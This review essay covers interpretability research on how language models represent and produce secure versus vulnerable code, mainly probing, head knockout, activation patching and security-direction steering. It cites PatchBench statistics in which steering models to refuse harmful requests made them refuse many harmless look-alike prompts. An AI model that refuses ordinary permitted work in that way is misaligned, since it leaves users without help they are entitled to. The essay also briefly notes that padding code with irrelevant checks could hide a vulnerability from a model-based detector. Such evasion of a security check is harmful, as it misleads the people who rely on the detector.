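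The audit left out runs in which a model noticed a flaw and repaired it, so the 72% is not the rate at which models ignore flaws they have noticed. Han and colleagues found such repairs when they checked secure programs from six models that had received no warnings. In the models' reasoning, 45 alarms pointed to drafts that were truly vulnerable and that the models later corrected.

The prompt's overall effect is stronger evidence than the audit that the models have knowledge they don't use. The prompt named no specific flaw, yet it raised the share of secure and working programs from 4.5–14.4% to 55.5–66.2%, depending on the model and benchmark. The models must already have known how to avoid many of these flaws. The result also counts against the idea that the last layer keeps this knowledge from reaching the output, because ordinary words in the prompt were enough to make the models use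 it. The effect may be smaller on larger tasks. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports on a study in which a simple instruction to follow best practice helped by only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks set in whole code repositories. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote a vulnerable version.

Two kinds of failure make up the 72%. In some runs the model left out a protection on the grounds that the prompt hadn't asked for it or that another part of the system was responsible. These runs are the clearest cases of a model leaving in a flaw it had recognized. But the model justified these omissions in its reasoning, which doesn't look like formatting overriding a security signal at the last layer.

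In other runs, the model's code addressed the right problem but didn't fix it. One check blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects, which an attacker can use to reach those addresses. In another run, this one without the hardened prompt, Qwen had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Its reasoning listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, but the check it wrote covered only slashes and empty strings. With the prefix `evil.com#`, the request goes to evil.com, because the host name ends at the `#`.

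*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) likewise concludes that a model can recognise a vulnerability without being able to act on it, and finds this most visible in flaws that take several steps to repair. A stronger internal signal might help a model that omits a protection it has learned, but it would help less if the model hasn't learned that redirects can bypass its check. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 72% belong to each kind.

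## Do the parts that carry the signal also cause safe code?

The attention heads from which a probe can best read the security of code are often not the ones that most affect whether the model writes secure code. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yan and Yao found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read security from a head and how much that head affected it, though their test could miss a real relation. Steering removed more vulnerabilities at heads chosen by knockout than at heads chosen by probe, but it also produced less working code. *Dissecting the Black Box* reports larger effects from removing components, but with weaker controls.

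### From program pairs to 256 heads

Yan and Yao's 9,342 pairs of Python programs cover five weakness types: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection, missing certificate checks and unsafe deserialisation. They trained their probes only on the 4,260 pairs in which both programs answer the same prompt, so a probe can't succeed by detecting differences between prompts.

The programs in a pair can still differ in many ways besides the flaw. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify the pairs by the size of the difference, and only 6 to 9% differed by a single small edit. In the rest, one program was a restructured or largely rewritten version of the other.

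Besides the layer probes, which reached 71 to 87% accuracy, Yan and Yao trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads. For each weakness type, they then silenced the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time. Their measure of a head's effect is

Δ = average over pairs of (δ with the head silenced − δ in the intact model)

where δ is again the model's preference for the safe text over the vulnerable one, in log-probability per token. In the earlier example, silencing a head lowered δ from 0.10 to 0.04. The scores of the two texts behind those figures might be:

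| | Safe text | Vulnerable text | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Head silenced | −0.70 | −0.74 | 0.04 |

The head counts as promoting safe code because Δ is negative. But silencing it made both texts harder to predict, by 0.20 per token for the safe text and 0.14 for the other. The head might do something general, such as repeating variable names, that happens to matter slightly more in the safe text.

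Across the 256 heads, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and Δ was close to zero for every weakness type, ranging from −0.072 to 0.023. For each type, the head with the largest effect ranked between about 64th and 250th by probe accuracy. These ranks add little evidence beyond the correlations, since five heads picked at random would all fall outside the top 63 about a quarter of the time.

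In other models too, the states a probe reads best are not always the ones that influence the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but those states didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, the states at those positions did affect the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B and separated the features that feed a probe from those that feed the output. Removing the features that fed only the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing those that fed only the output always did. This result partly follows from how the study sorted the features, but it does show that a probe can draw on features the answer doesn't need. *Decodability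 is Not Causality* (2026) found some features that influenced both the probe and the model's behaviour, so a probe can still be a useful first guide.

### What could hide a correlation

Testing only the top 256 heads narrows the range of probe accuracy, which weakens any correlation between accuracy and effect. If the two were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2 across all 1,024 heads, the correlation among the top quarter by accuracy would be only about 0.10. With 256 heads, chance can shift it by about 0.12 either way, so a weak relation could easily go undetected. A correlation of 0.5 across all heads would still be about 0.27 in the top quarter, and Yan and Yao would have seen it.

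The probe ranking of heads is also noisy, like the ranking of layers, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. For path traversal, no head reached 65% accuracy, so the order of the heads may be due in good part to chance.

A more serious problem is that Yan and Yao correlated probe accuracy with the signed effect. Suppose that two heads with accurate probes have effects of −0.06 and +0.06, and two with inaccurate probes have effects of −0.01 and +0.01. The accurate heads' effects are six times as large, but the correlation is zero because the positive and negative effects cancel. The model does have some heads that favour safe code and others that favour vulnerable code. Correlating accuracy with the absolute size of the effect would show whether heads with more accurate probes also have more influence.

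Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that a model never encounters a head output of exactly zero in training, so part of the effect of setting the output to zero may come from the unfamiliar state. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another program, would reduce this risk. Yan and Yao themselves suggest using values from a contrasting run.

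Huang also found that a natural way to program a knockout doesn't isolate a head. A transformer multiplies the outputs of all heads in a layer by one matrix, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. Zeroing a slice of this result removes part of every head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct knockout, and the two methods' five most important heads had none in common. Yan and Yao say they take each head's output before the mixing step, which is the right place.

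Finally, Yan and Yao measured the effects on finished texts and averaged them over all tokens, though the choice between safe and vulnerable code may depend on only a few. In a program of 200 tokens, a head that raises the log-probability of 10 security-related tokens by 0.4 each changes the average by 0.02, the same as a head that raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. When the model writes its own code, one different token early on can also change everything that follows, which a fixed text can't capture. Measuring the effect on new code requires intervening while the model is writing.

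### Steering at the chosen heads

Yan and Yao intervened by steering. For each head, they computed the mean-difference direction v from the same-prompt pairs. They then added it to the outputs of either the heads with the most accurate probes or the heads whose knockout most reduced the preference for safe code. They tested this on 274 new questions from the SecCodePLT benchmark, with 51 to 70 for each weakness type. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged, and the second is the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged to work correctly. The last column shows the results when a second direction, explained below, was also added.

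| Weakness type | No steering | Probe-chosen heads | Knockout-chosen heads | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
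| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 | 33.1 / 63.7 | 21.1 / 51.6 | 15.8 / 65.2 |

Steering at the knockout-chosen heads left fewer vulnerabilities of all five types than steering at the probe-chosen heads. The average difference is 12.0 points (Yan and Yao's introduction gives 14.6, which doesn't match their table). CodeQL flagged 59 programs with the knockout-chosen heads and 91 with the probe-chosen ones. Cross-site scripting accounts for 18 of the 32 additional programs, and certificate checks account for only one.

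This is better evidence than the correlation, because knockout and steering are different interventions and can give different results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict the best layer to edit.

However, the advantage disappears on Yan and Yao's combined score. They multiply the share of working programs C by the share without a flagged vulnerability, 1 − V. The knockout-chosen heads won on cross-site scripting and certificate checks, the probe-chosen heads won on the other three types, and both averaged 42.2%. (The product is not the share of programs that are both working and safe. If half the programs work and half are safe, the product is 25%, but the share that are both could be anything from 0 to 50%.)

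The comparison also doesn't separate the choice of heads from the strength of steering. For each method and weakness type, Yan and Yao report the number of heads and strength α that gave the best combined score on the test questions. For cross-site scripting, the best strength was 1 at the probe-chosen heads and 2 at the knockout-chosen ones. Steering the probe-chosen heads more strongly might have removed more vulnerabilities but broken more code. Comparing the two sets at settings that break the same amount of working code would separate the effect of head choice from that of strength.

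Even equal values of α do not mean equal pushes. Yan and Yao state that dividing v by the standard deviation σ of each entry makes α the number of standard deviations moved, but their printed formula doesn't do that:

z ← z + αv/σ

If an entry has v = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the formula adds 0.2α, which is 2α standard deviations. If v = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it also adds 0.2α, but this is only 0.4α standard deviations. Heads whose outputs vary little can therefore receive a much larger push relative to their usual range.

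Large pushes can take a model into states it would not reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions along a mean difference did this even when the model's behaviour looked right. They consider such states harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about them. But an unusual state can activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, and that pathway may still produce the expected answer. Steering at a head could therefore make code safer even if the head plays no part in the model's usual choice.

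Yan and Yao give no figures for a needed control, which is to apply the same direction at the same strength to a random set of heads. They say that random heads had no effect, as they expected, because such a set "almost never intersects the small causal set". That reasoning doesn't hold for sets of the size they used, because 32 heads drawn at random from the 1,024 have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 32 chosen by knockout. Drawing the random heads from the 256 candidates would be fairer, since both methods chose from that group.

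### A second direction for working code

Steering towards safe code at the knockout-chosen heads lowered the average share of working programs from 57.7% to 51.6%. To reduce this loss, Yan and Yao added a direction for correctness and called the method DuoSteer. From programs that CodeQL classified as safe, they paired working programs with broken ones, forming about 400 pairs for each weakness type. The correctness direction is the mean difference between the working and broken groups, and they injected it at the heads whose knockout most affects correctness. A head chosen for both safety and correctness receives the sum of the two pushes.

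DuoSteer raised the average share of working programs to 65.2%, while the share of flagged programs fell further, to 15.8%. Unsafe deserialisation improved most, with CodeQL flagging none of the 51 programs and GPT-4.1 judging 48 correct. For path traversal, the model did better without steering, because vulnerabilities fell by only 2.9 points while working programs fell by 11.5.

DuoSteer has two strengths and two sets of heads to tune, and Yan and Yao tuned them on the test questions. As a check, they also chose the settings using 100 separate pairs per type. The combined score still exceeded the unsteered model's for four of the five types, though by less than 1 point for code injection. The largest gain in the combined score, for deserialisation, was 73.3 points when the model always took the most probable token, but 29.9 points when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Unit tests broadly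 supported the GPT-4.1 judge's assessments. The share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialisation and fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting.

Yan and Yao attribute the success to separate placement, because the heads for safety and correctness are mostly different. Their figures don't favour this explanation. DuoSteer gained most over safety steering alone where the two sets of heads overlapped most:

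| Weakness type | Heads in both sets | Gain in combined score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 25 of 64 | 50.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 of 32 | 14.5 |
| Code injection | 16 of 64 | 10.7 |
| Path traversal | 4 of 32 | 3.4 |
| Certificate checks | 2 of 32 | 0.0 |

Five cases compared after the fact are weak evidence, and the benefit might come just from having a second direction with its own strength. Still, some separation seems to help. Yan and Yao tested a single direction from vulnerable, broken programs to safe, working ones, and it did worse than DuoSteer on every type.

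The kind of repair may matter more. In 71% of the deserialisation pairs, the safe program replaced a dangerous call with a safer one, usually in much the same way. In 64% of the path traversal pairs, GPT-4.1 could not identify one main kind of repair. A direction that favours one particular replacement would have worked well on deserialisation and badly on path traversal.

### Safe code by another route

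A plain warning removed almost as many vulnerabilities as DuoSteer. When Yan and Yao listed relevant pitfalls in the prompt, the average share of flagged programs fell to 16.8%, but the share of working programs also fell, to 40.1%. The question here is whether the warning changed the same heads in the same way.

For each weakness type, they took the head with the strongest knockout effect and compared its average output on answers with and without the warning, using only prompts where the warning had changed a vulnerable program into a safe one. The head's output changed, but in a direction almost perpendicular to its safety direction, with a cosine below 0.02 (0 is exactly perpendicular).

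Yan and Yao conclude that prompting and steering complement each other. Their result also raises doubt about whether the safety direction marks security in general. If it did, the new difference should have pointed partly along it, because they computed both by comparing average outputs for safe and vulnerable answers. The words of the warning also affect the head's output and could have hidden some agreement between the two, and the test covered only one head per weakness type. Still, the result suggests that the model can write safe code without moving its most influential head along the direction that steering uses.

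### The replication on a second model

The replication used Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and 2,500 pairs that the model had written. Steering at heads chosen by knockout lowered the average share of flagged programs from 26.9% to 15.7%, and DuoSteer lowered it to 14.2%. DuoSteer's combined score was higher than the unsteered model's on all five vulnerability types, but the gain was clearly significant only for cross-site scripting, where it was 20.1 points.

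For Qwen, the paper reports neither probe-chosen heads nor a correlation between probe accuracy and knockout effect. The replication therefore supports the claim that steering at knockout-chosen heads makes code safer, but not the claim that probes pick the wrong heads, which rests on one model.

### Side effects on neighbouring tasks

Yan and Yao tested whether code still worked only on the kinds of task that invite the five weaknesses, so they could have missed damage to other code. Their deserialisation result, for example, doesn't show whether the steered model could still write code to load a file that the same program had just saved.

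In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for refusals of harmful requests. They use "activation patching" to mean steering, which does not involve copying states between runs. They collected 400 cases where open models gave harmful answers, 50 for each of eight models. They then used four published methods to steer four of the models to refuse. For each harmful prompt, they also tested ten similar but harmless ones. Five had the same structure, and five reused its key words in an innocent context.

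Most of the damage did not show up on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One method, CAST, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it also reduced the share of harmless neighbours that the model did not refuse from 97.1% to 70.8%. AST, which steers on every prompt, reduced that share from 98.8% to 28.4% in Gemma-3-4B.

Researchers could build similar neighbours for code. To test steering against SQL injection, one set would contain harmless code that uses database vocabulary, such as code that prints an example query in a tutorial. Another would contain harmless code with the same structure as an injection, such as code that pastes a customer's name into a greeting. If steering adds pointless placeholders to these programs or breaks them, it probably succeeds on SQL injection partly because it makes the model avoid code with that vocabulary or structure,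 whether or not the code is risky.

### A circuit for detecting vulnerabilities?

*Dissecting the Black Box* used Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, to classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. The intact model detected 100% of the vulnerable functions. It detected 6% without layer 11, and about half without just 20 neurons in layer 7.

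The starting figure is 100% because the study tested removal only on functions that the intact model had classified correctly. The percentages imply 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If these were all the correct cases, the intact model had classified only 35% of the vulnerable functions correctly, but 94% of the safe ones. It would have labelled most functions "safe", with the 83 vulnerable functions as exceptions. This strengthens the suspicion that disrupting the model only returns it to its usual label.

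Nor does removing layer 11 simply blind the model to vulnerabilities:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions classified correctly | Safe functions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Without layer 11, the model got 35% of the safe functions wrong. If it called all of those functions vulnerable, it gave that verdict to 35% of the safe functions but only 6% of the vulnerable ones, so it still distinguished the two groups, with the verdicts reversed. If it instead gave invalid answers that the study counted as errors, removing the layer harmed its ability to answer at all. A breakdown of the wrong answers would show which happened.

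The 20 neurons are a more precise target, because silencing them left 94.1% of the safe verdicts unchanged. However, the study chose the neurons whose average activation was highest on vulnerable functions relative to safe ones, and it doesn't report the effect of silencing 20 other neurons, or of silencing these 20 on a different task. It also lacks such comparisons for the layer results, since it removed only layers 6, 7, 10 and 11.

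Huang shows how such comparisons can change a conclusion. Knocking out the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for a word-copying task reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, on examples Huang had not used to choose the heads. Knocking out random sets of five heads reduced it by 0.029, and knocking out other heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.051. The five heads therefore mattered for copying, but knocking them out also harmed arithmetic, and a larger repeat found no reliable sign that the harm was specific to copying.

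*Dissecting the Black Box* also proposes that some attention heads respond to signs of safe code, such as a bounds check, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads stay inactive. If so, an attacker could hide a vulnerability by adding irrelevant checks.

The evidence is that certain heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens in safe functions and spread it more widely in vulnerable ones. The study scores each head with

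I = (m vulnerable − m safe) + 0.5 × (H safe − H vulnerable)

where m is the average of the head's largest attention weight and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. A negative score marks a "safety detector", and the top-ranked head scored −0.49.

Differences in function length alone could produce such scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens detects nothing. In a safe function of 300 tokens, its largest weight is 0.003 and its entropy is ln 300, or 5.70. In a vulnerable function of 900 tokens, its largest weight is 0.001 and its entropy is 6.80. Its score is about −0.55, which would put it at the top of the list.

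The vulnerable functions were probably longer than the safe ones, though the study doesn't report their lengths. It reports 25,000 to 220,000 active entries per layer for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A hidden state in this model has only 2,304 entries, so these counts must be totals over many tokens.

The only published head knockout also contradicts the explanation. Silencing a detector of safe code should make the model label more functions as vulnerable. But when head 2 in layer 0, one of the study's five top detectors, was silenced, the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions and still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones. No knockout results are available for the two heads described in the study as most critical, which are in layers 5 and 7.

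### Two prompts that differ only in where a value comes from

Patching between closely matched prompts would avoid many of these problems. It replaces an internal state with one the model produced on a similar program, so it doesn't require setting the state to zero or shifting it by a large amount. The prompts can also share the pasted query and the words that might serve as clues.

Consider a program in which `request` holds values sent by a visitor, and `catalog` holds values fixed by the programmer:

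```python
def find(request):
    catalog = {"q": "lamp"}
    x = request["q"]
    y = catalog["q"]
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + x + "'")
```

This is the visitor prompt. In the constant prompt, the two middle assignments become

```python
    x = catalog["q"]
    y = request["q"]
```

and everything else stays the same. Only the visitor prompt contains an SQL injection, because the query uses `x` in both. Each prompt contains the same words the same number of times. If the tokenizer treats `request` and `catalog` as one token each, every position lines up. After the code, both prompts ask whether a visitor can change the SQL command, and the model answers yes or no.

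Let D be the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The experimenter first checks that D differs between the prompts. If a model answers "yes" to both because it objects to any pasted query, there is no difference to trace. Suppose instead that D is 3 for the visitor prompt and −1 for the constant prompt. The experimenter runs the constant prompt again and replaces the residual-stream state at one position, after one layer, with the matching state from the visitor prompt. The effect is

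(D patched + 1) / 4

so a patched D of 1.2 gives an effect of 0.55. Repeating this for every position and layer might give results like these invented ones for a model with 32 layers:

| Position | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source of `x` | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The source of `y` | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `x` inside the query | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
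| Last token of the question | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

As in the earlier patching experiments, the 0.95 and 0.99 are almost guaranteed. The third row is more interesting because the token `x` in the query is the same in both prompts. Any effect there means that the model has moved information about the value's source to the place where the program uses it.

The second row is a control, because patching the source of `y` turns `request` into `catalog` in a line that doesn't affect the query. A large effect there would mean that the model responds to the presence of the word `request` without tracking which variable received it. In half of the programs, the line for `y` should come first, so that the model can't rely on the order of the two sources. Other programs should use different names and tasks.

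Zhang and Nanda give reasons for several of these choices. They recommend score differences over probabilities because probabilities can hide components that work against an answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 in the constant prompt, a patch that opposes "yes" can lower it by at most 0.03, however much the patch changes the raw scores. They also advise patching single layers before trying several at once. In GPT-2 XL, patching windows of 3 to 10 layers produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Their experiments from 2023 used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but neither argument depends on a model's size.

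They also found that changing different words in a prompt can reveal different heads. Here, a second pair of prompts could keep both assignments fixed but query `x` in one and `y` in the other. Patching would then trace how the model determines which variable the query uses.

Close matching also limits interaction effects in patching estimates. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that these estimates include interactions between the copied state and the rest of the run. The interactions grow with the distance between the original state and its replacement. That distance was large for the two SQL injection prompts in Phi-1.5, while the prompts here differ in two tokens.

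To test whether a site is specific to security, the experimenter can repeat the patches with an unrelated question, such as whether the query reads from the table `items`. If the site is specific to security, the answer should stay the same. The experimenter should also choose the important sites on one set of programs and measure their effects on another.

These patches explain verdicts on finished code. To test whether the same information also guides writing, the experimenter can replace the final query with a comment requesting the item named `x`, followed by an unfinished call that ends in `WHERE name =`. D then becomes the score for a question mark minus the score for an apostrophe. A model may well favor the placeholder just as strongly in both prompts, because programmers recommend it whatever the source of the value. This pair of prompts then couldn't show any influence of the source.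 If D does differ, the experimenter can patch the state at `x` in the comment and let the model finish the program, to check that the finished code also passes the value separately from the command.

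## What does steering along a security direction show?

Steering along a security direction shows that the direction can influence the code a model writes. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered, or that the direction represents security. Wendlinger and colleagues studied one such direction in six open models, and *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) tried the same method on cryptographic code. The effect ranged from almost nothing to a 13-percentage-point increase in the share of programs that were secure.

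### A direction from an answer letter

The six models are Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, with 16 billion. Wendlinger and colleagues took over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets for each of Python, C/C++ and Java from a synthetic dataset. They showed the model both snippets of a pair, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one it chooses, without mentioning security. In the printed example, the vulnerable snippet pastes a user's input into a shell command, and the corrected one passes it to the `ls` command as a separate argument.

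They then append each answer in turn, whichever one the model would have preferred, and record the hidden state at the letter:

v = average over pairs of (h at the secure snippet's letter − h at the vulnerable snippet's letter)

The secure snippet is (A) in about half of the pairs, so v can't simply encode a letter.

This design removes several surface clues. Both runs contain the same two snippets, so no word in the prompt differs between them, and the letter alone carries no information about security. To separate the two answers, the model has to connect the letter to a snippet and to something that distinguishes that snippet from the other.

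The direction could represent length rather than security. In the Java data, the secure and insecure versions differ by 158.6 characters on average. Wendlinger and colleagues treat this difference as a source of noise. But if the secure version is usually longer, labeling whether the model chose the secure snippet is nearly the same as labeling whether it chose the longer one.

The direction v may also partly encode whether the answer given is the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. If that is usually the secure snippet's letter, the hidden state could reflect the difference in probability without any information about why the snippet is better. To test this, v could be computed only from pairs in which the model favors the vulnerable snippet. If v mainly encoded the more probable answer, it would reverse.

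A direction for functional correctness gives a partial answer. Wendlinger and colleagues put bugs into working programs, asked the same (A)/(B) question and compared the resulting direction with v at layer 15. The cosine similarity was 0.02 in Llama 3.1, 0.09 in Llama 2, 0.19 in CodeLlama, 0.30 in StarCoder2 and 0.44 in DeepSeek. If the two directions share a "right answer" component and are otherwise perpendicular, and the component makes up the same fraction of each direction's squared length, then the cosine equals that fraction, which would be 2% in Llama 3.1 and 44% in DeepSeek. The low cosine in Llama 3.1 is evidence that v contains little of this component only if the model can distinguish the working programs from the broken ones, because otherwise its correctness direction wouldn't contain the component at all.

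### How stable the direction is

About 50 pairs are enough to compute v, since the result already has a cosine similarity of around 0.99 with the vector from the full dataset. This suggests that the pairs differ in a consistent way. But any feature that most pairs share, including a surface clue, would converge just as quickly, so the convergence isn't evidence that v represents security.

Wendlinger and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which uses no labels, to Llama 3.1. At layer 15, the first component reflects the chosen letter, and the second clearly separates secure choices from insecure ones. They found no such separation at layers 5 and 25 and infer that early and late layers contribute little to the concept. That inference is weak, because the signal could lie along the third component or a later one.

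The directions for different programming languages are similar, with cosine similarities at layer 15 ranging from 0.58 (Python and Java in Llama 3.1) to 0.95 (Python and C++ in CodeLlama). The shared question format can't explain this by itself, since the correctness direction came from the same format and points a different way. A common style in the synthetic data could contribute, but directions from two other Python datasets also resembled the original. The similarities among the three were 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2 and 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1. So v doesn't just reflect one dataset, although in Llama 3.1 the choice of data matters more than the paper's word "negligible" suggests.

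For weakness types, the paper used only vulnerable snippets and recorded activations at the last token. Snippets with unsafe `eval()` calls, unsafe deserialisation, memory errors and missing input validation formed visible clusters. According to the text, these clusters emerge at layers 20 to 25, after the general security concept. The paper's own classifier results contradict this, with an F1 score that peaks at 0.72 at layer 14 and is only 0.44 to 0.48 from layer 20 to layer 25. The classifier used just two principal components, so the later layers may hold more information than these scores suggest. Still, the scores don't support the claim that models represent security first and weakness types later.

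### Are models aware of flaws as they write them?

The claim that models are "often aware" of their flaws is based on how closely v aligns with the layer 15 state at each token of a program. Wendlinger and colleagues show one example, which compares a secure password-hashing function with a version that uses the weak hash function MD5. The three tokens most aligned with v are in the secure function, and the three most opposed to it are in the insecure one.

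The paper mentions measuring several generated programs but reports no counts, and one example can't support "often". Colouring the three highest and three lowest tokens also produces a pattern for any two functions, because some tokens always rank highest and lowest. With MD5, the name alone reveals the flaw, so the direction could be responding to the name.

Low alignment with the security direction at the token `md5` shows at most that the model represents what it has just written, as with a probe applied after `hashlib.md5`. The alignment would have to drop at an earlier token to show that the model represented the insecure choice before writing it.

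Hidden states have a large average component, and depending on its angle to v, neutral code can score positive or negative along v. Zero is therefore not a natural dividing line. Measuring harmless code with no security content would give a baseline.

The claim remains a hypothesis until someone tests it properly. Researchers could collect programs that the model wrote, mark the first flawed token in each vulnerable one, and count how often the alignment fell below a fixed threshold before that token. As with the models' written verdicts, they would also need the same count for secure programs, up to a comparable point, to measure false alarms. Wendlinger and colleagues propose a real-time detector that works much like this, and building it would have supplied these counts.

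### Steering the choice and the code

Adding v to Llama 3.1's hidden states changed its choices between (A) and (B) most at layers 13 to 15, and the model was easier to steer towards the insecure snippet than towards the secure one. This difference may only reflect how often the model picked the secure snippet without steering, which the paper doesn't report. If it did so in 80 of 100 pairs, steering towards security could change at most 20 choices, while steering the other way could change up to 80.

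The more demanding test used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 unfinished programs in C/C++ and Python. Unit tests check whether each completed program works, and a program counts as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second scanner, SonarQube, flags it. Wendlinger and colleagues used the Python direction for every language, at one layer per model, and added it at every token of the prompt and the answer. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs:

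| Model | Working programs, unsteered → steered | Secure share of working programs, unsteered → steered | Secure and working, reversed / unsteered / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 31.6 / 33.0 / 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 50.6 / 49.7 / 52.9 |
| Mistral | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 37.1 / 44.2 / 48.7 |
| DeepSeek | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 47.3 / 52.8 / 60.3 |
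| CodeLlama | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.9 / 42.1 / 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 42.2 / 45.5 / 46.4 |

In all six models, steering along the security direction raised the share of programs that were both secure and working, by 4.0 percentage points on average, though StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. Steering in the reverse direction lowered the share by 2.6 points on average, but raised it slightly in two models. So although steering towards insecure choices was easier than steering towards secure ones, the same was not true when the models wrote code.

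Llama 3.1, the model behind most of the analysis of the concept, is the exception. Steering improved its code mainly by making more of it work. Among working programs, the secure share rose by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Yet the security direction in this model is almost perpendicular to the correctness direction, so the angle between two directions is evidently a poor guide to what steering along one of them will change.

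Stronger steering did affect security in Llama 3.1. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 57.8% at a strength of −3 to 62.2% at 2, then fell to 59.9% at 3. This graded response is better evidence than a single comparison, although the best setting was less than a percentage point better than no steering.

On CWEval, which tests security by running the code, steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points in the four models tested. In three of the models, fewer programs worked with steering, but more of those that worked were secure.

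Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, argue that researchers must measure security and function on the same programs, which most earlier work did not do. For example, when a comment stressing security preceded the code, 81.7% of StarCoder2's distinct programs that compiled passed the scanners, compared with 64.1% under steering. But with this prompt the model often wrote only comments, and just 13.7% of its output was both secure and working, compared with 46.4% under steering.

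Constrained decoding, which forces or forbids particular keywords, outperformed steering alone on CodeGuard+, reaching 59.2% on Llama 3.1 and 62.4% on DeepSeek. Adding steering raised these scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points. In the same comparison, the row for steered Mistral almost exactly repeats the earlier figures for unsteered CodeLlama, so it is probably a copying error.

### The same method on cryptographic code

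Lu and colleagues built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten misuses of cryptographic functions. One program in a pair might create a 1,024-bit key and the other a 2,048-bit key, with the task and the rest of the code unchanged. They put these pairs into Wendlinger's (A)/(B) prompt and extracted a new direction for each of five models.

They compared it with a direction from Sandoval's method, which contrasts instructions to write secure and insecure code, and with their own method, CrypSteer. CrypSteer averages the hidden states over each program and subtracts the misuse version from the secure one. It scales every difference to the same length, so that large repairs don't dominate, then takes a principal component that points the secure way in as many misuse categories as possible. The table gives the percentage of 6,000 generated programs per model and condition that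 made the secure choice:

| Model | No steering | Answer letter | Contrasting instructions | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 | 75.5 | 66.6 | 77.1 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 68.7 |

The answer-letter direction worked very well in Llama but hardly at all in DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had gained the most on CodeGuard+. Lu and colleagues used the same layer and steering strength for all three methods in each model, and they acknowledge that tuning each method separately could improve its results. Still, success with one model and benchmark did not reliably predict success with another.

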